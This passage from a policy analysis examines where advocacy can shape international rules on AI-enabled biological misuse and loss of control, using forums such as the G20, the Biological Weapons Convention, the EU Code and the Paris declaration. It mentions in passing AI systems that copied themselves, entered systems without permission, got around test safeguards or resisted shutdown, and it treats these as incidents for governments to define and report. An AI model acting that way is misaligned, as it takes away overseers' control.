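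A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news", and Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team". Curi relies partly on unnamed sources, and two of them disagreed about whether Musk appeared by video because of poor coordination. The division of powers is easier to check. Commerce contains CAISI, the American member of the network of safety institutes, and the office that controls exports of advanced chips. The science office has no comparable regulatory powers, but its director speaks for the government at international meetings.

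A power–interest grid with one square for the United States would hide this. It would also leave out the Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, and the State Department, whose Under Secretary presented the plan to use AI for verifying the biological weapons ban. A better map lists each office separately, with the forums where it speaks, its powers and the date of the information. Tsebelis's theory allows for this by treating a government as a collective player with its own internal rules, but the researcher then has to find out what those rules are.

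Public positions can also hide an unsettled debate. While American officials were urging G20 members not to create new AI regulators, the administration was still considering an AI body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. It had also finished, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. The speeches alone would have made the government seem more opposed to oversight than it was.

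### Do AI companies have too much say over safety rules?

Much of the critics' evidence concerns access and money. Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta addressed the G20 meeting by video, and four more technology executives were due to speak in person the next day. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers all digital policy. Neither the G20 appearances nor the lobbying spending shows that a safety rule changed. The American request for no new regulators probably pleased many of the executives, but Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI months before they spoke.

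The case that companies shape outcomes is stronger where they write the rules themselves, as with the danger thresholds, which they promised in Seoul to define. Governments openly left this decision to them, so researchers don't need to trace hidden lobbying to show their influence.

The industry as a whole probably did not control the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, however, since Meta, one of its largest members, rejected the code for going too far. Other companies may still have softened the text before they signed. The drafters published three versions between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final one that July, so researchers could compare the changes with any comments companies made public.

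On this evidence, companies have too much influence over voluntary safety thresholds, but the claim about the EU's rules is unproven. Excluding companies would not be a good remedy, because they know things about unreleased models that nobody else does. Regulators with enough testers of their own would depend less on what companies choose to tell them.

### Do catastrophic risks crowd out other concerns?

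Some researchers and rights groups argue that warnings about future catastrophes draw attention and money away from present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance. They are suspicious partly because of who funds work on catastrophic risk. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had also funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. The fellowships show that money can buy access to policymakers, but not that other concerns received less attention as a result.

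Comparing drafts of the EU's Code is a more direct way to test for influence. The first public draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final list of four risks that every signatory must consider omits it but keeps biological misuse and loss of control. Groups worried about catastrophe may have set these priorities. Companies may instead have wanted a shorter list, or lawyers may have decided that discrimination didn't meet the AI Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced models. The drafts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

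In survey experiments published in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. This weakens the argument that the public can only worry about one set of dangers at a time. It is weaker evidence about diplomats, who have limited time to negotiate and limited space in the texts they draft.

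Catastrophic risk has recently lost space in international forums, as the Paris and New Delhi declarations show. The complaint that it draws attention away from other harms fits the narrow agenda at Bletchley Park better than anything the summits have produced since. The groups concerned with each also overlap more than the complaint suggests. The Future Society, for example, campaigns on loss of control and biological threats, and includes threats to children's safety and rights in the same set of dangers.

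## Where can advocacy change an outcome?

Advocacy is most likely to change an outcome when a forum is about to decide something, someone inside it will propose the advocate's wording, and the decision would change what AI companies, DNA suppliers or laboratories do. Few forums meet all three conditions. For biological misuse, the best opportunities in 2027 are probably the next review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention and the EU's rules for AI and biotechnology companies. For loss of control, they are probably the follow-up to a declaration that nine governments signed in Paris in November 2026, and Britain's G20 presidency.

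An "ask" is the specific decision or wording that advocates want from a forum. A useful ask is narrow enough that anyone can check whether the forum adopted it, such as "publish the results of biological tests on a common form" rather than "take biological risk seriously".

### Breaking leverage into steps

Advocacy leverage is how much an advocate's effort in a forum raises the chance of a real change in conduct. An estimate needs five quantities:

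- *a*, the rise in the chance that the ask enters the text because of the advocate's work
- *d*, the chance that the forum then adopts the text
- *i*, the chance that the adopted text changes what somebody does
- *v*, the value of that change
- *c*, the cost of the work, in money or months

Leverage is *a* × *d* × *i* × *v*, divided by *c*, where *a* is how much a campaign raises the chance of the outcome it seeks. If a chair is 60% likely to include some wording without a campaign and 70% likely with one, *a* is 0.10. If the chair would include it anyway, *a* is zero.

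Suppose advocates ask for a shared template for reporting tests of biological misuse. It would require testers to state which model version they used, its settings and safeguards, who took part, and how uncertain the result is. The numbers below are invented to show the method, and value and cost are each assumed to be the same everywhere.

| Forum | *a* | *d* | *i* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
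| Biological weapons talks | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| EU Code of Practice | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.028 |
| G20 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0032 |

The Geneva talks get the highest *a* because any friendly delegation can propose a sentence. But one objection can block the text, and any agreed text would mostly encourage governments to act. Outsiders have less chance of changing the EU's Code, but the Commission does not need unanimity, and companies that sign the Code have promised to follow it. The G20 scores poorly at every step because leaders have room for only a few sentences on AI.

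On these guesses, about one in 36 campaigns aimed at the EU would cause the change, compared with one in 67 in Geneva and one in 313 at the G20. The G20's other two factors multiply to 0.16, so it overtakes the EU only if *a* exceeds 0.175, almost nine times the guess in the table. A value that high might be realistic for someone the host government had asked to draft the paragraph, but hardly for anyone else.

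The least realistic assumption is that the two versions are equally valuable. The Code applies to general-purpose models, so it leaves out most biological design tools, and no Chinese company has signed it. The biological convention's 189 member states could apply a template to universities and small firms as well. If the Geneva version is worth 1, the EU scores higher only when its version is worth more than about 0.54. At 0.5, the EU's score falls to 0.014, slightly below Geneva's. An advocate who mainly fears novices with chatbots would value the EU version well above 0.54, while one who fears experts with genome-design models would value it below that.

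The amount of work a campaign takes can also reverse the order. If the values are equal again but the EU campaign takes six months of work and the Geneva campaign takes three, the Geneva campaign scores slightly higher per month of work (0.0050 against 0.0047).

The steps also affect each other. A version of the template that required companies to publish might double *i* in Geneva to 0.6 but cut *d* from 0.5 to 0.2. The product would then fall from 0.015 to 0.012. In a forum that works by consensus, the tougher sentence could also delay paragraphs that have nothing to do with AI, and the formula does not include that delay.

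### Do multiplied guesses mislead?

Critics have good reasons to distrust this kind of arithmetic. If each of the three guesses for the EU were double the true value, the product should be 0.0035 instead of 0.028, and the EU would drop from first to second, barely ahead of the G20. Nobody can check the guesses against experience, because forums seldom face the same request twice. People also tend to guess too high for the forum they already work in. Splitting one event into many steps and giving each a cautious probability can make almost any plan look hopeless.

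An alternative is to set conditions that a forum either meets or fails, and to rank only those that meet all of them:

1. The forum will make a relevant decision within the next 18 months.
2. Its mandate allows the ask.
3. A particular official or delegation is willing to propose it.
4. No participant with a veto has firmly rejected it.
5. Somebody identifiable would have to act differently if it passed.

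For the biological template, the G20 meets the first condition but probably fails the fifth, because a leaders' declaration does not require companies to fill in a form. The biological weapons talks meet the first two conditions, and an advocate could find out whether they meet the next two through a few conversations in Geneva. For the EU, the advocate would first need to learn when the Commission plans to revise the Code. The formula does not show this timing, although a campaign that starts a year before the revision begins may achieve nothing.

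The conditions also have a weakness, because they can rule out a forum that narrowly fails one test but would be extremely valuable. The arithmetic is therefore most useful for finding out which guess matters most. In the example, it shows that more research on the G20 would be a waste of time unless the advocate has unusual access to the host, but that finding out which developers each text would cover is worthwhile.

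### The same exercise for loss of control

Advocates could ask for a common definition of a reportable incident, such as any case in which an AI system copies itself without permission, enters computers it has no authority to use, or keeps running after an order to stop. At present, a company might have to report an AI system's escape to the European Union while American and Chinese officials have no agreed reason to warn each other.

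Advocates can rule out the biological weapons talks, because their mandate does not cover loss of control and no amount of work would change that. A campaign could also add little in the EU, where the Code already lists types of serious incident, including a model copying itself to outside systems. Advocates could achieve more by offering the Code's wording to other forums as a first draft.

The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 is a better place to start. In the version published on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements "to align on incident classification" and of sharing information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents". They have not defined such an incident, so somebody will have to write the definition. Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed.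 The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

The G20 moves up from last place on this question. Britain, which will host the G20 in 2027, already wants developers to report incidents quickly, so an advocate would be helping the government pursue an existing goal. The G20's members include the United States and China, but they decide by consensus, so adoption would still be uncertain.

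The US–China channel for AI incidents would be the most valuable forum to influence, because it links the governments of most frontier developers, but the talks are closed. It could still be the best target for a scientist in one of the established unofficial dialogues. A small charity would do better to work on the Paris follow-up first and then the G20.

The order changes mainly because different parties have to act in each case. Forums with wide membership or legal force over companies are better suited to a biological template, because it needs to reach many laboratories and toolmakers. An incident definition needs to reach only a handful of developers and the governments that would warn each other, so small groups that include them are a better fit.

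### When do openings appear?

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers one explanation for why a forum suddenly takes up a proposal it ignored for years. Based on interviews with American officials and others who worked on health and transport policy, the book describes three streams that usually run separately: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists have ready, and political conditions such as a change of government. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens, often briefly. Some windows are predictable, such as a scheduled review, and others follow a crisis.

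The autumn of 2026 looks like a good time for advocacy on loss of control. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That week, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. It does not mention biology, where there had been no comparable incident.

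Kingdon's theory explains how subjects reach an agenda better than it predicts what a forum will adopt. Policy windows are also easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. The theory's advice to draft wording early still seems sound, because there is little time to write it once ministers ask for it.

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied campaigns on subjects such as human rights and the environment in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). They found that groups ignored by their own government can send evidence to allies abroad, who persuade other governments or international bodies to put pressure on that government. They call this the boomerang pattern. For example, an Indian biosecurity group might show European officials that Indian DNA suppliers do not screen orders, and those officials could raise the issue in trade talks.

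Such campaigns work best, in their account, when the harm is bodily, the victims are vulnerable and the chain from cause to harm is short. Biological misuse meets the first two conditions, but there are no victims yet for campaigners to introduce to ministers. Loss of control fits less well because the causal chain is long, running through training, deployment, permissions and a failure of oversight. The target must also be sensitive to pressure, and neither the US nor the Chinese government is easy to embarrass on AI. Holding governments to what they have said may be more promising. For example, advocates can ask any government that signed the 2024 Seoul statement what happened to the planned risk thresholds.

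Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) described how a new norm, meaning a shared expectation of proper behaviour, spreads. Committed individuals first persuade a few governments. After a tipping point, others join quickly, partly to protect their reputation, and eventually people take the norm for granted. They found that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have joined, and that it also depends on whether these include "critical" states, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. A third of the UN's members would be about 64 countries. The September appeal began with 20 and was still open to others. For loss of control, the two critical states are the United States and China. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists both as absent from the appeal, along with India.

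Advocates can also choose a different forum or help create one. This makes sense when one participant blocks progress and the others could achieve something useful without it. The campaign against landmines is the classic example.

### Leaving a consensus forum: the landmine campaign

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They first worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where governments decide by consensus. The convention's review conference ended in May 1996 with tighter limits on mines but no ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments back to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban they had not yet negotiated.

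Only governments that wanted a ban could participate fully in the new talks, and at the final round in Oslo they could vote if they failed to agree. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

All the theories fit this case reasonably well. Surgeons and survivors made the problem visible, the campaign had a simple proposal ready, and a sympathetic minister gave it political support. The harm was physical and its cause was obvious. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban, and that number doubled in the next seven months. But researchers built the theories partly on this and similar campaigns, so the fit is weak evidence that the theories can predict outcomes.

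The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade has almost stopped. China, India, Russia and the United States never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave because they feared a Russian attack.

Organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite the landmine treaty as proof that middle powers and civil society can produce binding rules without the largest military powers. The treaty does show this, but whether such rules would help with AI depends on whose conduct has to change. Every country that gave up mines reduced the danger on its own territory, even if Russia kept its mines. If 122 countries without a frontier developer banned uncontrolled self-replication, they would not make a laboratory in California or Hangzhou any safer unless they also kept its products out of their markets.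 A coalition that included the EU could do that. The comparison fits DNA screening much better, because each country that acts closes some of the gaps.

### Rehearsing a decision: the Trieste simulation

The InterAcademy Partnership, which helped write the Tianjin guidelines, worked with the US National Academies to test a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention while governments were debating one. More than 75 experts from 40 countries met online on 14 November 2023, according to the Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation*. A smaller group met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. The topic was AI's benefits and risks for biosecurity and for cooperation under the convention, according to the Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

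The simulated mechanism combined a body open to all with a small expert group, and the exercise covered how to choose topics and experts and how to keep the work transparent. The 38 experts in Trieste, from 32 countries, stressed the need for continuous review of AI trends relevant to biological weapons. The organisers, judging their own exercise, concluded that such a mechanism could work and would help the convention deal with new challenges.

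They presented the results at the Geneva talks on 11 December 2024. Twenty-six people attended in person, from countries including China, India and Pakistan, and more than 50 joined online, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *Watch the recording of IAP side session in Geneva*.

The mechanism in the 2026 draft has the same two levels. Delegates were already discussing such a body and the organisers set out to test it, so the similarity does not show that Trieste caused the design. The simulation probably helped more with the later steps in the chain. If governments create the mechanism, people who have practised running one can start sooner, which makes its advice on AI more likely to be useful.

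The two-day meeting in Trieste could not rehearse the political disputes, because the invited scientists had no reason to argue over sanctions, voting rules or money, the subjects that held up the real talks. But it took far less time and effort than the four years of negotiation. Advocates for an incident definition could copy the method by giving officials from several countries the same fictional escape and asking each whether they would report it.

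### Setting a deadline: the Red Lines call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* instead sets a deadline, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society organised the call and launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. Its examples of possible red lines include AI systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human permission, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down. The campaign does not endorse any particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

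The organisers suggested a route through the diplomatic calendar, which makes the result unusually easy to check.

| Suggested step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Governments endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India, February 2026 | The New Delhi Declaration contained none. |
| The UN's scientific panel writes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | The panel's announced plans cover other topics. |
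| The UN Global Dialogue sums up a set of red lines, July 2026 | None appeared in the Co-Chairs' four areas of convergence. |
| A General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement opens the way to treaty talks by the end of 2026 | By early December, governments had not opened negotiations. |

Governments will therefore almost certainly miss the deadline. The campaign did hold six workshops in five countries within six months, and its organisers have dealt with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They report that the same six risks came up at every workshop, including biological and other mass-casualty weapons and loss of control. This suggests agreement among people who chose to attend a workshop on red lines, but it is weaker evidence about the views of governments that stayed away.

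Parts of the idea have also reached official texts. The September appeal asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. On 7 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). It is unclear what the campaign contributed to either event, because scientists had proposed red lines in Beijing 18 months before it began, and the leaders gave recent incidents as their reason for acting.

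The organisers narrowed their request while there was still time to act on it. *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026), dated 24 September, repeats the deadline and then focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The organisers want governments to set a common, independently verified limit on it, agree standards for reporting incidents, and open negotiations. This request is easier to check than the broader original call, but it leaves out biological weapons. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, also welcomed the leaders' appeals but wanted practical solutions to follow.

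A new deadline has already replaced the old one. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He will be out of office by then (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). That weakens the deadline, because he will no longer have the authority to enforce it.

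### How advocacy can do harm

An advocate who wants a diplomat to take biological misuse seriously may be tempted to explain exactly how a safeguard fails, which can spread dangerous detail. Even general warnings can inform the wrong people. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed the potential of biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

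The reporting template raises this problem. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository that could include the methods testers use to attack a model's safeguards. They did not settle who decides what counts as sensitive. For biological tests, a safer template would have a public page with the overall result and its uncertainty, and a restricted annex for the prompts and procedures. A team led by Microsoft researchers found that DNA screening could miss AI-designed proteins. It told suppliers and waited for a fix before publishing in 2025, and it put the most sensitive data under controlled access.

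Advocates risk splitting their effort. Several groups now use "red lines" for different demands. GPD (2026), a digital rights organisation, applies the term to biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems. These are serious concerns, but a diplomat who hears two lists under one name can reasonably reply that civil society should agree on one. Each additional forum also stretches small delegations, so a new initiative may take a supporter away from an older one.

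**Advocates can win weak texts that stand in for action.** The Paris declaration divided people who usually work together. CeSIA complained that it is too weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk. AI Safety Connect, which had written the September statement with CeSIA, endorsed the declaration. So did SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

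There are reasons both to welcome the declaration and to be sceptical of it. It names biological weapons (as part of a wider category) and loss of control, which the 2025 Paris summit did not. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, a period that the EU's AI Act covers poorly. However, a minister can now answer questions about AI safety by citing their government's signature. The wording is also slightly unsettled, because the Dutch government's version lists "verification" among the results that governments urgently need and the Canadian version omits it.

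A weak text is still useful if it gives someone a task and a deadline. The Paris declaration assigns tasks but no deadlines, so its value will depend on whether anyone follows up. Before negotiations start, advocates can write down the weakest wording they would accept, because after months of effort almost any result will feel like a success.

### Decisions from December 2026 through 2027

By the time a meeting starts, it is usually too late to influence it. Officials settle most of a summit text in the weeks before, and a new request needs time to pass through several ministries. For the Geneva summit in June, an advocate should have wording ready by about February. The last column gives the most useful thing that could still change.

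| Date | Decision | Risk | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–11 December 2026 | Final session of the biological weapons Working Group, Geneva | Biological | Disputed passages only; new asks are too late |
| 14–15 December | G20 leaders' summit, Miami | Both | Whether leaders discourage new AI bodies |
| 14–16 December | Annual meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention | Biological | Dates of the Tenth Review Conference |
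| 31 December | Red Lines deadline; Guterres leaves office | Both | Whether the next Secretary-General adopts his request for a framework |
| 15 January 2027 | Cut-off for company reports in the OECD's next analysis | Both | Whether companies describe their biological and control tests |
| 3–4 May | UN Global Dialogue, New York | Both | Whether the "common understandings" name either risk |
| 21–22 June | AI summit, Geneva | Both | A public register of past commitments; wording on both risks |
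| From September | General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact | Both | Whether the UN's panel and Dialogue continue |
| October | US rules on DNA screening finish phasing in | Biological | Whether Congress extends them to private buyers |
| November | G20 leaders' summit under Britain's presidency | Mainly loss of control | The Manchester Compact, including how to define an incident |
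| 23 November | One year since Guterres's request | Both | Whether governments have a framework, or at least a draft |
| 2027, expected | Adoption of the EU Biotech Act | Biological | Details of screening duties and advice on AI tools |
| 2027, no date yet | Tenth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention | Biological | Whether to create the scientific mechanism and put AI on its agenda |
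| 2027, no date yet | Review of Security Council Resolution 1540 | Biological | Whether to encourage DNA screening |
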